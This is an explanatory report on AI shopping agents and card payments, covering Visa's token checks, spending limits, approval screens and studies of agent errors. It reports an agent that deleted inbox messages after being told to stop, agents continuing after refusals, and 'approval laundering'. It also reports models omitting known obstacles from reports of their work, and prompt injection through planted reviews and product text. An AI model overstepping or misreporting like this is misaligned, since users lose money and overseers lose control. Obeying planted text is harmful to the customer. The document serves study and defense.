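The Trusted Agent Protocol helps the shop, but the customer's bank still has to decide within moments whether to approve a payment that software started. The bank's fraud screening looks for unusual behaviour, and an agent that pays at an unfamiliar shop in the middle of the night may look unusual even when it is doing what the customer wanted.

The Token Assurance Framework should give the bank more information for judging a payment. Visa evaluates how a token was created and how it has been used since, and turns that history into a trust signal for each transaction. Suppose the headphones customer confirmed the card with a code from the bank and has since made twenty undisputed purchases through the agent. The bank should then see a stronger signal than for a token created ten minutes ago on an unknown phone. Visa is also adding data on the type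 of transaction, where the token is being used and who is paying.

Visa expects banks to decline fewer legitimate payments as a result, but its announcement included no figures on how well the signal works. A score based on history will also be least informative for new tokens, and almost every agent token is currently new.

### What the checks can prove

If every step works, Visa can show which agent made the purchase, which card it used and which instruction it was following. It can also show that someone who could unlock the customer's device confirmed that instruction. This gives a bank far better evidence for deciding whether a charge is fraudulent than a card number alone.

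None of it shows that the agent chose well. A computer can easily compare $140 with $150, but Visa has described no step that checks whether the headphones are wireless. The agent could buy a pair with a cable, or pay $140 for a pair that another shop sells for $90, and the payment would still go through. The instruction may also be out of date. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* notes that an agent may act on something the customer said days or weeks earlier. By then, the customer may have bought headphones elsewhere.

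An agent with a good record can still be deceived. Worldpay gives the example of an agent that has placed legitimate orders with 500 merchants. At the next shop, it follows an instruction that someone planted in a customer review and orders an item its user did not want. Nothing in the cart or the token shows that the order is wrong.

Forestell was more optimistic. In *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), he described purchases that go wrong even though the customer really intended to buy and the merchant did its job, and said Visa was changing its tokens and data capture "to make sure that problem doesn't happen". The changes should stop an agent from paying the wrong amount, and perhaps the wrong shop. If the agent buys the wrong headphones for the right amount, the changes can at most help the customer prove the mistake afterwards, provided the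 agent recorded what it bought.

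## Spending limits and merchant restrictions

ChatGPT Wallet can work without spending limits for now because the user approves each order. Limits will matter more once users can delegate purchases entirely. OpenAI expects full delegation "over time", according to the statement Steele quotes. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) uses "eventually", and neither gives a date.

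A user who delegates in this way approves a class of purchases in advance. The agent can then buy anything in that class without asking again, so a badly chosen limit could be expensive.

Neither Visa nor OpenAI has announced default spending limits. The $150 in Forestell's headphones example was the customer's own budget, and PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* used a $500 ceiling for a hotel or flight as an illustration. The companies also haven't said whether users would have to set a limit.

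### Types of limit

A spending limit caps what an agent may spend, either on one purchase or over a period. A merchant restriction limits where the agent may buy, by category or by name. Either can have an expiry date. With only one of these controls, the agent still has wide discretion over either where it buys or how much it spends.

| Control | Example | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
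| Ceiling per purchase | No payment over $150 | Buy a $140 pair of headphones every day |
| Ceiling per period | No more than $300 a month | Spend the whole $300 on one bad purchase |
| Allowed category | Only electronics shops | Buy a television from any electronics shop |
| Allowed merchants | Only Best Buy and Target | Buy anything that Best Buy or Target sells |
| Expiry date | Permission ends on 20 December | Spend without limit until 20 December |

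Visa's tools for companies that build agents offer only some of these limits as ready-made settings. In Visa's developer guide, a purchase instruction has fields for an amount and an expiry time but none for a category or a monthly total, and the agent can name a merchant only as a "preferred" one. Yet Mark Nelsen, Visa's global head of consumer products, included merchant categories among the settings when he described the system to PYMNTS in April 2025. Visa may handle categories elsewhere in its system, or it may not have finished that part.

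Basis Theory compares a purchase instruction to telling an assistant "you can spend up to $500 on electronics, but only until Friday". Its software has separate fields for the amount and the deadline, but "electronics" would have to go in a free-text description, which might restrict an agent only loosely. In the company's sample code, the customer approves $500 to plan and book a trip to Europe, and the agent then requests card details to buy two widgets from Amazon. These are placeholder values, so they don't prove that Visa would allow the purchase.

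### Four pairs of headphones

Suppose a customer sets a limit of $150 per purchase but no monthly limit. The agent buys headphones for $140, fails to register that the order went through, and tries again. After four orders it has spent $560, and the limit would not stop a fifth because each payment is under $150.

With an added monthly ceiling of $300, the first two purchases go through, bringing the total to $280. The third and fourth fail because either would bring the total to $420. The customer ends up with one unwanted pair instead of three.

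A ceiling per purchase limits total spending only if there is also a limit on the number of purchases. With a $150 ceiling per purchase, a limit of two purchases a month would have the same effect as the $300 ceiling. Card issuers can already set limits of this kind. *Spend rules*, a guide from the card-issuing technology company Highnote, includes one on the number of authorizations.

With a monthly ceiling that resets on the first, the agent could buy two pairs on 31 January and two more on 1 February, spending $560 in two days. A rolling 30-day period would prevent this. Visa and OpenAI have not explained how they would measure the month, or whether a returned pair would still count toward the limit.

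One of the sample requests in Visa's developer guide raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A customer asks for a list of back-to-school supplies and wants the total kept under $100. If the agent spends $60 at one shop and $70 at another, each payment is under $100 but the total is $130. Someone has to add up the payments to enforce that limit, and the guide doesn't explain whether Visa does.

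### Merchant category codes

A rule such as "only electronics shops" depends on merchant category codes, four-digit numbers that describe a merchant's main line of business, such as 5732 for electronics shops. The acquirer assigns the code, which accompanies each authorization request. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) covers the codes.

The merchant category code identifies the type of shop, not the items bought. If a customer wants an agent to buy headphones and restricts it to electronics shops, the agent can also buy laptops and gift cards there, but it can't use a department store that sells the headphones for less.

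The codes also vary widely in how specific they are. Marqeta's *Card network certifications 2025*, from another card-issuing company, lists 14 codes that Visa introduced on 17 October 2025. One is for the airline Air Baltic, and the rest are for hotel brands and groups, including Moxy and Bulgari. A company could therefore use category codes to let an agent book a room at a Moxy and block it from booking one at a Bulgari, but could not use them to allow headphones and block televisions.

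Category rules are probably most useful for keeping an agent away from whole lines of business, such as gambling. Some issuers already set limits by category. Revolut applies weekly limits to card payments based on the merchant's registered type of business, according to its *Setting a monthly spending limit*.

### Who approves the merchants

Published accounts of the merchant rule differ. In its release, Visa gave "merchant categories" as an example of a control. The Associated Press listed "approved merchants for shopping" among the guardrails but did not say who would approve them. Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026) reported that the agent could use customers' cards only at merchants approved by OpenAI.

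Under a category rule, a user could let the agent buy from any electronics shop. A user with a personal list might allow only Best Buy. If OpenAI kept the list, shops would have to apply to OpenAI, as they did for Instant Checkout, and the user might have no say in which shops were on it.

The Global News report that shops need OpenAI's approval is probably wrong. The story draws on Associated Press material, and neither of Visa's texts mentions such approval. The requirement also fits badly with the claim, which Global News repeated, that the agent could buy from potentially any vendor that accepts Visa. Quartz, like Visa, described the rule as a restriction on types of merchants. In November, OpenAI presented its wallet as a way to pay that businesses can accept with their existing systems, which would make little sense if each shop first needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI would probably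 still block some shops, such as known scams.

### Who enforces the limits

OpenAI, Visa and the customer's bank could each enforce a spending limit. Which of them does so matters, especially when the agent itself makes a mistake.

OpenAI has the most information. Its software can use the customer's request, the product page and the seller's name, so it could apply rules that no bank could, such as "only new headphones sold by the manufacturer". But if the spending limit exists only in the agent's instructions, an agent that misreads a price could check the wrong figure against the limit. OpenAI could avoid this with a separate, conventional program that blocks any payment over the limit, regardless of what the agent has concluded. It has not explained which approach it will take.

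Visa advertises "network-level controls" on its developer page. Nelsen told PYMNTS that Visa loads the customer's instruction into VisaNet, its payment processing system, and sends a purchase to the issuing bank only if everything matches. Visa already offers similar controls for business cards, called Visa B2B Payment Controls. One rule blocks online purchases above a set amount, and another blocks purchases outside selected countries. Visa should therefore easily be able to enforce a dollar limit for an agent.

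Such a limit would hold even if the agent later went badly wrong, but Visa gets the limit from the agent. If the agent records $1,500 instead of $150, Visa will enforce the wrong number unless the customer notices the mistake when confirming.

The agent can also ask Visa to change the limit. According to the December 2025 version of the developer guide, it must then report how and when the customer was verified, but including the customer's passkey data is optional. A request to cancel an instruction must include an identifier of this kind, so Visa requires more proof to cancel an instruction than to raise its limit. This may be a mistake in the documentation. If it isn't, Visa would be relying on the company behind the agent to check that the customer wanted a higher limit.

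In a September 2025 podcast, Visa's Rubail Birwadker said that Visa compares the attempted purchase with the customer's own prompt before it issues the one-time code for the payment, according to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*. However, the developer guide makes both the prompt and the product's name optional. The amount and the expiry time are the only limits that Visa can count on having for every purchase.

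The customer's bank can enforce a limit without relying on the agent. Revolut lets customers set a monthly limit in its app and declines any payment that would exceed it. The limit also covers the customer's own spending on the card, so an amount that suits an agent, such as $300 a month, might be far too low for a household. Customers can already avoid this problem by giving the agent a card they use for nothing else, provided the bank offers a monthly limit and the wallet accepts the card.

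A monthly ceiling also depends on which purchases each company can count. ChatGPT Wallet accepts Visa, Mastercard and American Express, and Visa can't add up what the agent spends on the other two networks. A customer with one card from each network and a $300 ceiling on each card could lose $900 in a month. OpenAI could count its agent's purchases on all three networks, but not those that another company's agent makes with the same cards. Developers who use Basis Theory can't look up what an agent has spent once it has used the card details at a checkout, so they would need to keep their own records.

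If a dot orders through a connected shop account, it may not use an agent token. In that case, Visa's agent limits would not apply, and the customer would depend on OpenAI and the bank.

### Difficult purchases

Tax and shipping can push an ordinary purchase over the limit. If a pair of headphones has a list price of $145, sales tax of 8% adds $11.60 and shipping of $6 brings the total to $162.60. A customer who asked for headphones "under $150" may have meant the list price and be happy to pay the total. But Visa's guide requires the agent to submit the total and treats tax and shipping as optional details, so the payment should fail.

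The agent could allow for this by recording a slightly higher limit. Highnote similarly advises customers who want a $500 limit to set it at $505 or $510 to cover cash machine fees. But an agent could also use the extra room to buy a more expensive product. With a limit of $165, it could buy a $152 pair with free shipping, which comes to $164.16 with tax. Birwadker has acknowledged that Visa may be over-correcting for fraud at this early stage, according to PPC Land, and customers may agree if a $12.60 difference stops a purchase.

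A free trial that renews causes the opposite problem, because the charges are too small to reach the limit. Suppose the agent signs up for a music service that is free for the first month and then costs $14.99 a month. Each payment is well below both the $150 limit on a single purchase and a $300 monthly limit. By the end of the first year, the customer has paid $164.89, which is more than the single-purchase limit.

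The expiry date might prevent this, depending on how the token works. Basis Theory supplies card details that work only once, so a renewal should fail. But Visa's guide has an optional field for recurring payments, with "WEEKLY" as the sample value, so Visa evidently expects agents to set up some recurring payments. Basis Theory tells developers to contact its support team about subscriptions. Blocking all renewals would be simple but would also cut off subscriptions that customers want.

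A marketplace that takes payments for thousands of independent sellers may appear to the customer's bank as one merchant with one category code. If so, a customer who allows the marketplace by name or category allows every seller on it. OpenAI's software can read the listing, so it is better placed than Visa or the bank to apply a rule about sellers, such as a minimum rating.

A counterfeit pair at $149 could pass every check, because the price is under the ceiling, the shop has the right code and the permission hasn't expired. A list of allowed merchants would help against a fake from an unknown shop, but not against one from a seller on an allowed marketplace. A strict price limit may make the problem worse, since counterfeits are often among the few products that fit the budget.

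### Which losses the limits cap

A monthly limit of $300 on the card, for example, means the customer can lose at most $300 in a month, whether the agent repeats an order, misreads a price, falls under a thief's control or makes a mistake that nobody foresaw. Without an expiry date, however, losses could still reach $3,600 in a year.

Limiting the agent to a short list of trusted shops should keep it away from most fake ones. A rule based on merchant category would block far fewer of them, since a fake electronics shop can have the same category code as a real one. Neither restriction caps how much the agent can spend.

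None of these controls prevents a bad purchase that stays within the limits. Such purchases may be common, because AI models failed 42.8% of the test runs in a shopping benchmark that Visa (2026) published in November.

Link, Stripe's wallet, has a version for agents, and its help page divides complaints in a similar way. Link handles charges that exceed what the customer approved, but sends customers to the company behind the agent if the agent chose the wrong product.

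Setting lower limits reduces customers' possible losses but means they have to step in more often. Another sample request in Visa's guide is for a flight from Austin to Chicago for up to $350. An agent with a $300 monthly limit could not buy a $350 ticket, even if the customer had bought nothing else that month.

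## When the user must approve a purchase

Suppose an agent is about to buy a $12 cable and a $140 pair of headphones. If the user has to approve every purchase, the agent sends two requests. With a $50 approval threshold, it buys the cable and asks only about the headphones. If the user has given a standing permission, meaning advance consent to a class of purchases such as electronics up to $150, the agent buys both without asking.

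News coverage of the June deal mixed up these arrangements. ChatGPT Wallet currently uses the strictest one, which requires the user to approve every purchase, but Visa and OpenAI expect to loosen it.

### What "required approvals" meant

In its June release, Visa gave "required approvals" as an example of a possible control. Its explainer was more specific, describing guardrails "that the consumer or business sets", including "required approval thresholds". A threshold makes sense only if the agent can make some purchases without asking, so the user would decide when the agent had to ask. Axios similarly reported that users would be able to set approval requirements and would eventually not have to check out manually every time.

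The word "required" is easy to misread as "required by Visa", and some reporters made that more likely. Schisgall, in *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*, changed "such as" to "including", which makes a list of examples sound like a list of features. Global News went further and reported "mandatory approval procedures". It also wrote that customers would have to approve transactions during a "beta stage", which neither of Visa's texts mentions. According to Ortutay and Sweet, Forestell told the Associated Press that Visa expected agents to ask users to approve most purchases at first. Global News turned this forecast about most purchases into a rule for all of them.

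The product released five months later matched the Global News story on this point. OpenAI requires a security check for every wallet purchase, whichever of the three networks the card belongs to. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Plus subscribers in the United States also had to approve their purchases when OpenAI extended the wallet to them on 2 December. But OpenAI chose to launch its wallet this way, and Visa had not promised it in June.

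### OpenAI's confirmation rules

OpenAI has had a rule about asking before a purchase since it released Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* explains that the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. One of its examples is buying the wrong pair of shoes, which would inconvenience the user. OpenAI therefore wanted explicit confirmation before risky steps such as completing a purchase. In the launch announcement, which Futurism quotes, OpenAI wrote that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order.

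Operator did not always work as it should. In February 2025, it "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people, which cited a report at the time by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler.

OpenAI kept the rule for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, which was supposed to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. On some websites, the user also had to watch it work. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* warned that these measures "don't eliminate all risks". The company has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work.

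In both products, the rule seems to have depended largely on the AI model asking for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how this can fail. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

ChatGPT Wallet has a stronger safeguard. According to Pogorelec, the card network issues the token only after the user approves the purchase, so an agent that skips this step should have no card number to pay with. This is probably the wallet's biggest improvement on Operator, where the agent could press the shop's "order" button without approval.

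The safeguard does not cover orders that a dot places through a connected shop account. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that "you choose what it can do on its own", but it is unclear whether that choice extends to these orders. If it does, the dot could order from a connected shop without asking, even if the user approves every wallet purchase.

### What the approval screen shows

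Approval protects a user only if the screen shows the facts that matter, the user reads them, and the agent then buys exactly what the screen showed.

ChatGPT Wallet shows the items, the total and the card, according to Constantin. The total is especially useful because it lets a customer who asked for headphones under $150 and sees $162.60 with tax and shipping decide whether to pay the extra $12.60. A spending limit would block the payment without giving the customer that choice.

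Published descriptions of the screen do not mention the seller, the delivery date, the return policy or automatic renewal, although the screen may show some of these. The free music trial that later costs $14.99 a month has a total of $0 on the day of approval, so a user who checks only the amount would miss the later charges.

The information needed to judge an action "may not be located in the action", according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on how agents should ask for approval. For example, the second request from the agent that keeps reordering the same headphones looks exactly like the first, and a user who assumes that the first order failed will probably approve it. Link, which also asks its users to approve each agent purchase, tells them to check their account activity and the merchant's order history when they are unsure whether an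 order went through. It would be easier if the approval screen showed that the user had bought the same headphones four minutes earlier.

Software developers have more experience with poor approval screens, because coding agents often ask permission to run commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request gave the user too little information. Some requests showed a short, routine-looking command that ran a whole script, without showing what the script would do. Most people will find "headphones, $140" much easier to judge than a command, so this problem is probably milder in shopping. But a product name can also omit important information, such as that the headphones are counterfeit.

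### How carefully people check

Yan's August 2026 experiment is the closest available test of whether people catch purchases they did not ask for. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user requested. Two of the seven were purchases: $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

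One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. That rate is high partly because 30 of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without the call, the rate falls to 32.4%. About a third of the group approved each unrequested purchase (12 people for the insurance and 11 for the lounge pass), even though they saw a plain description with the price.

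Some people may have read the request and decided that $12 for insurance was a good idea, so this doesn't prove that a third of them failed to read it. No real money was at stake, which may also have made people careless or generous. The timing is more informative. Participants in this group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which is long enough to read a sentence and a price but not to look up the seller or compare the price elsewhere.

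Approval did help in this experiment. Participants stopped most unrequested actions and still let through 94.1% of those the task required. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites 2026 research by Tang and colleagues in which supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative web designs, though it narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

A session of about 11 minutes cannot show how people behave after months of requests. Researchers have long known that people click through security warnings they see too often, and there are signs that people do the same with agents' requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned on automatic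 approval. They knew it was risky, but otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

These figures are weak evidence of how common the habit is, because reports of problems exclude everyone whose agent worked well. Programmers also get far more approval requests than shoppers do, so someone whose agent buys three things a week may stay alert for much longer.

The Face ID or fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet should stop a thief or a child from approving a purchase on the user's phone, but the user can still pass it without reading the order.

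### Whether the agent buys what the user approved

The amount should be fairly safe, because Visa's checks are designed to stop a charge that differs from the one the agent requested, but the product is less certain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work by Wang (2026) on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one that takes place. A shopping agent could do this by accident, for example by showing the user black headphones and then selecting the white pair at checkout. If both cost $140, nothing about the payment would look wrong, because Visa does not require agents to name the product.

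Whether the approval screen reveals a mistake depends largely on who or what writes its list of items, which OpenAI has not explained. If a conventional program copies the list from the shop's basket, the user sees what the shop is about to sell. If the AI model writes the list, it may repeat its own mistake. A model that has confused a wired pair of headphones with a wireless pair could show "wireless headphones, $140", and even a user who read the screen carefully would approve a correct price with a false description.

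An agent may also keep trying after the user refuses a purchase. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the person could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had tried to set. Similarly, if a shopper turns down a $140 pair because it costs too much, the agent might ask to buy the same pair from another shop. This is only a nuisance while every purchase needs approval, but if a standing permission covered the second shop, the agent could buy the pair without asking.

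### The case for asking less often

An agent that needs approval for everything saves less work than its makers promise. Futurism's *Double Agent* complains that users can't leave ChatGPT agent alone with any task that matters, because a person must be present before it takes the final step.

Having to be available to approve purchases is a bigger drawback for the user than the time the approvals take. At the eight seconds each that Yan's participants needed, a thousand approvals would take a little over two hours. But if an agent finds a cheap flight while its user is asleep, the fare may be gone by the time the user wakes up and approves it.

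Too many approval requests can also lead people to stop checking them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review that covers five commercial agents, warns that constant requests create a high risk of fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission. Often the only alternative was a second AI model that reviewed the agent's actions, and users had little or no control over that model.

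Yan found no sign that people became more careful when an agent asked them less often. In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless or necessary actions on its own and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the 40.3% in the first group, which decided on every action.

A third group, of 35 people, did worse. They first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The agent's approval requests fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but when it asked about actions they had not requested, they approved 66.8% of them.

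Part of that difference could come from the most cautious people choosing "never", so they saw fewer requests and dropped out of the calculation. But even counting all the actions their rules blocked, about 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% among people who decided everything case by case. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, since Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that fewer requests will sharpen attention.

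A better reason to ask less often is that some purchases are easy to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests saving stronger warnings and extra confirmation for actions that are irreversible or hard to recover from, and OpenAI also considered reversibility when it wrote its rules for Operator. A price threshold is only a rough guide to this risk. A $100 threshold would require approval for a $200 coat with free returns but not for a $90 nonrefundable train ticket, even though the ticket puts more money at risk.

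An approval threshold, like a per-purchase spending limit, doesn't stop many small purchases from adding up, so a user who relies on a threshold would also need a monthly limit.

### From approval to standing permission

Forestell has talked about reducing approvals since Visa launched its programme for agent purchases. In April 2025, he told O'Brien of the Associated Press that agents would at first check with the buyer about a specific plane ticket, but might later have permission to book a flight with any airline for up to $1,500.

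A user who approves the $1,500 budget instead of a specific ticket can't check the departure time, number of stops or price before the agent buys. The agent might choose a $1,480 ticket with two stops on a day when a direct flight cost $400. Groceries, which Forestell named among the errands that bore people, seem a better place to start because the customer buys much the same things every week and a mistake usually costs a few dollars.

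In June 2026, he told Ortutay and Sweet how the change might come about. After a customer had approved a thousand purchases, he said, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

If a user properly checked a thousand purchases and found none wrong, the agent's error rate on similar purchases would very likely be below 0.3%. But if the user stopped reading after the first fifty, the other 950 approvals would mostly show that the user kept pressing the button. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the same concern about systems that use past approvals to decide what to permit in future. Returns, complaints and refused requests would be better evidence of whether the agent was choosing well. Even a perfect record with groceries would be little evidence of how the agent handles flights.

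The timing of the offer also matters, because a user who is tired of approval requests has the strongest reason to accept and may also have been checking them least.

Under OpenAI's version of the plan, users would have to do more at the start, because they would set limits before approving purchases in advance. In the statement Steele quotes, OpenAI promises "enhanced safeguards" for this, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorized. Whether this advance consent would legally authorize each later purchase is a separate question. One decision would replace many, so a user who rushed it could be stuck with a careless rule for months.

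Many users may still want the agent to ask before it spends money. In Yan's experiment, 31 of the 35 people who set rules chose "ask" for spending. They had little reason to choose otherwise, since they were supervising an unfamiliar agent for a few minutes. They might feel differently after a year of grocery orders without problems. Users who do accept an offer like Forestell's should limit the permission to the task at hand. For instance, permission to spend up to $1,500 on a flight should end once the agent has bought one ticket.

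## How shopping agents err and how they are deceived

Suppose Forestell's customer asks for wireless headphones under $150 and the order goes wrong. The agent may have misunderstood the request and bought a pair with a cable. It may have chosen badly among real offers and overpaid. Someone may have deceived it with a fake shop that ships nothing or text planted in a product review. Or the agent may have exceeded its permission by adding a $25 protection plan the customer never mentioned.

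Researchers studied all of these failures in 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulated shops. Their results differ so much between models that an average for "AI agents" is a poor guide to how ChatGPT will behave. OpenAI's dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, a model that most of the shopping experiments did not test.

### Misunderstanding the request

A request for "comfortable headphones for running" leaves a lot open, such as whether earbuds count or a used pair would do. Few experiments isolate the errors this ambiguity causes, and the overall failure rate in Visa's shopping benchmark can't show how often agents misread the request.

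The clearest evidence comes from *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which sent agents to rebuilt scam websites with ordinary requests, such as booking a rental. On 105 tasks, different AI models raised the same main concern about a website but made opposite decisions. Some treated the user's request as permission to accept the site's terms, while others treated it as a limit on what they could accept. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner that would not count toward the rental, and then paid it.

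Misunderstandings are easier to correct if the agent reports what it could not do. If its price search fails, for example, it might buy the first suitable pair it finds and let the customer assume that it compared prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this, in which a model gets a task that needs a broken search tool. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave out the problem. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage such omissions.

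OpenAI's newest models seem to have lost some of that progress. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. It is unclear whether dots have similar instructions.

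### Choosing badly among real offers

An agent can understand a request and still pick a pair of headphones for a poor reason, such as its place on the page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this in a mock marketplace called ACES, rearranging products to see whether an agent's choice changed. Every model tested chose more often from the top row, but the favoured column varied by model. A seller whose product moved one column to the left could therefore gain sales from one company's agents and lose them from another's.

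When an AI agent working for the seller made small changes to a product's description, the product could gain substantial market share. The buying agents also sometimes concentrated their purchases on a few products.

Human shoppers have similar habits. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) cites research showing that they look more often at the centre of a display, while language models tend to prefer certain option labels and the first of two answers. Position bias alone therefore doesn't prove that agents shop worse than people. But if a million customers use the same model, they all get the same bias, and a seller who discovers it can profit from them all.

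In an experiment by Microsoft and Arizona State University, described in ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025), 100 AI customers bought from 300 simulated businesses. The leading models of the time did worse for their customers when they had 100 search results to consider than when they had fewer. This casts some doubt on one argument for shopping agents, that they can compare far more offers than a person would.

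Advertising can also lead an agent to act against its user's wishes. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) summarises a Princeton and University of Washington study that tested 23 models on flight booking. Fifteen of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in more than half of cases. The study deliberately set the user's interests against the platform's, so the result applies mainly to agents whose operators earn money from advertising.

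OpenAI and its rivals have since replaced the models in the two 2025 experiments, so those results are better evidence that such biases exist than of how large they are today. OpenAI's safety tests on newer models focus mainly on attacks and unauthorized actions, so a model can pass them all and still favor products in the top row.

### Fake shops

Harrison Tang, co-founder of the data company Spokeo, told CBS News that AI has made it much easier to copy a real shop's website (*Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*). The scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT showing users imitations of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, according to Automated Home. Russell & Bromley's website was no longer active, which gave imitators an opportunity. A writer for Tom's Guide lost $150 on a swimsuit after shopping with ChatGPT's help.

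In these cases, a person still had a chance to notice the fraud before paying. *ScamWorld* is the most detailed test of agents that handle the payment themselves. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment schemes and job offers, along with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying, even if it expressed doubts.

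| Model | Deceived on all scam sites | Deceived by sellers that would not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 27% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 49% |

The right-hand column covers the scam sites most like a fake headphones shop, and every model did worse on those than on scam sites overall. OpenAI's model did best in both columns but completed the fewest tasks on legitimate sites, at 94%.

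The agents were much better at recognising a scam when asked to look for one. In a separate run, Wu and colleagues asked whether each website was legitimate, and the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. They rarely investigated while shopping, and only 13 of the 492 runs in which they were deceived included a visit to an About, terms, reviews or contact page.

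In 45% of the deceived runs, the agent noted a specific risk but went ahead. Agents that raised a concern and still paid most often cited the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee. Such an agent could take a $150 limit on the price of headphones as permission to pay a surprise $40 "release fee". Wu and colleagues found no clear link between having a budget and going ahead after raising a concern, so spending limits probably don't make agents more reckless overall.

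The models went along with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent token protects the card number, which the agents rarely gave away in this test, but it does much less to stop them from paying scammers, which they did more often.

The percentages may not carry over to real shopping. Wu and colleagues made sure that a warning sign was visible before every payment, and for about half of the sites they had to add at least part of it. Fake shops outside the study may have less obvious warning signs. On the other hand, each test began with the agent already on the scam site, whereas a real agent might have chosen a different shop. The study also had no human shoppers for comparison.

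*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a higher figure from a Christmas shopping test. Nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Only Claude Opus never did. The two tests used different sites, so the totals aren't comparable, but both found large differences between models.

*ScamWorld* mostly covered AI companies' smaller, cheaper models, and OpenAI has already followed GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra is much more capable and may be harder to fool, but the study doesn't show whether it is.

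### Planted text

A real shop can also host an attack. In prompt injection, an AI agent mistakes text planted in a page or message for an instruction. In a case like Worldpay's planted review, the agent orders a genuine speaker from a real shop for a customer who wanted headphones.

In prompt injection, an attacker slips commands into the material a language model reads. The Decoder explains that models can't reliably tell these commands from the user's instructions. OpenAI compares the problem to scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder objects that scams exploit human inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. The comparison has become more apt, though. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, persuading the agent with a plausible story.

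Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what the user agreed to in signed "mandates", but the model that interprets the request also writes the mandate, so the signature can be valid on an order that an attacker has already changed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes one attack in which text in a product description changed how an agent ranked the products, and another that led an agent to disclose a different user's data.

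Google has since fixed some of the weaknesses, but *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) reached the same conclusion about the newer version. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which covers four systems including the Agentic Commerce Protocol behind Instant Checkout, concludes that the authorization, the payment and the service delivered must stay consistent from start to finish, and that checking each message separately is not enough. None of these studies tested Visa's system, but it also relies on the agent to record what the customer wants, so it probably has the same weakness.

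OpenAI publishes results for two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's rules. In an indirect attack, the instruction comes from someone else's content, such as a product page, so this kind matters more for shopping. According to the system card, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23%. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the smaller GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13%.

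At these rates, 10,000 attacks would succeed about 21 times against Astra and 287 times against Sol. These figures are only illustrative, because an automated attacker built to find weaknesses is probably much more effective than the average planted review.

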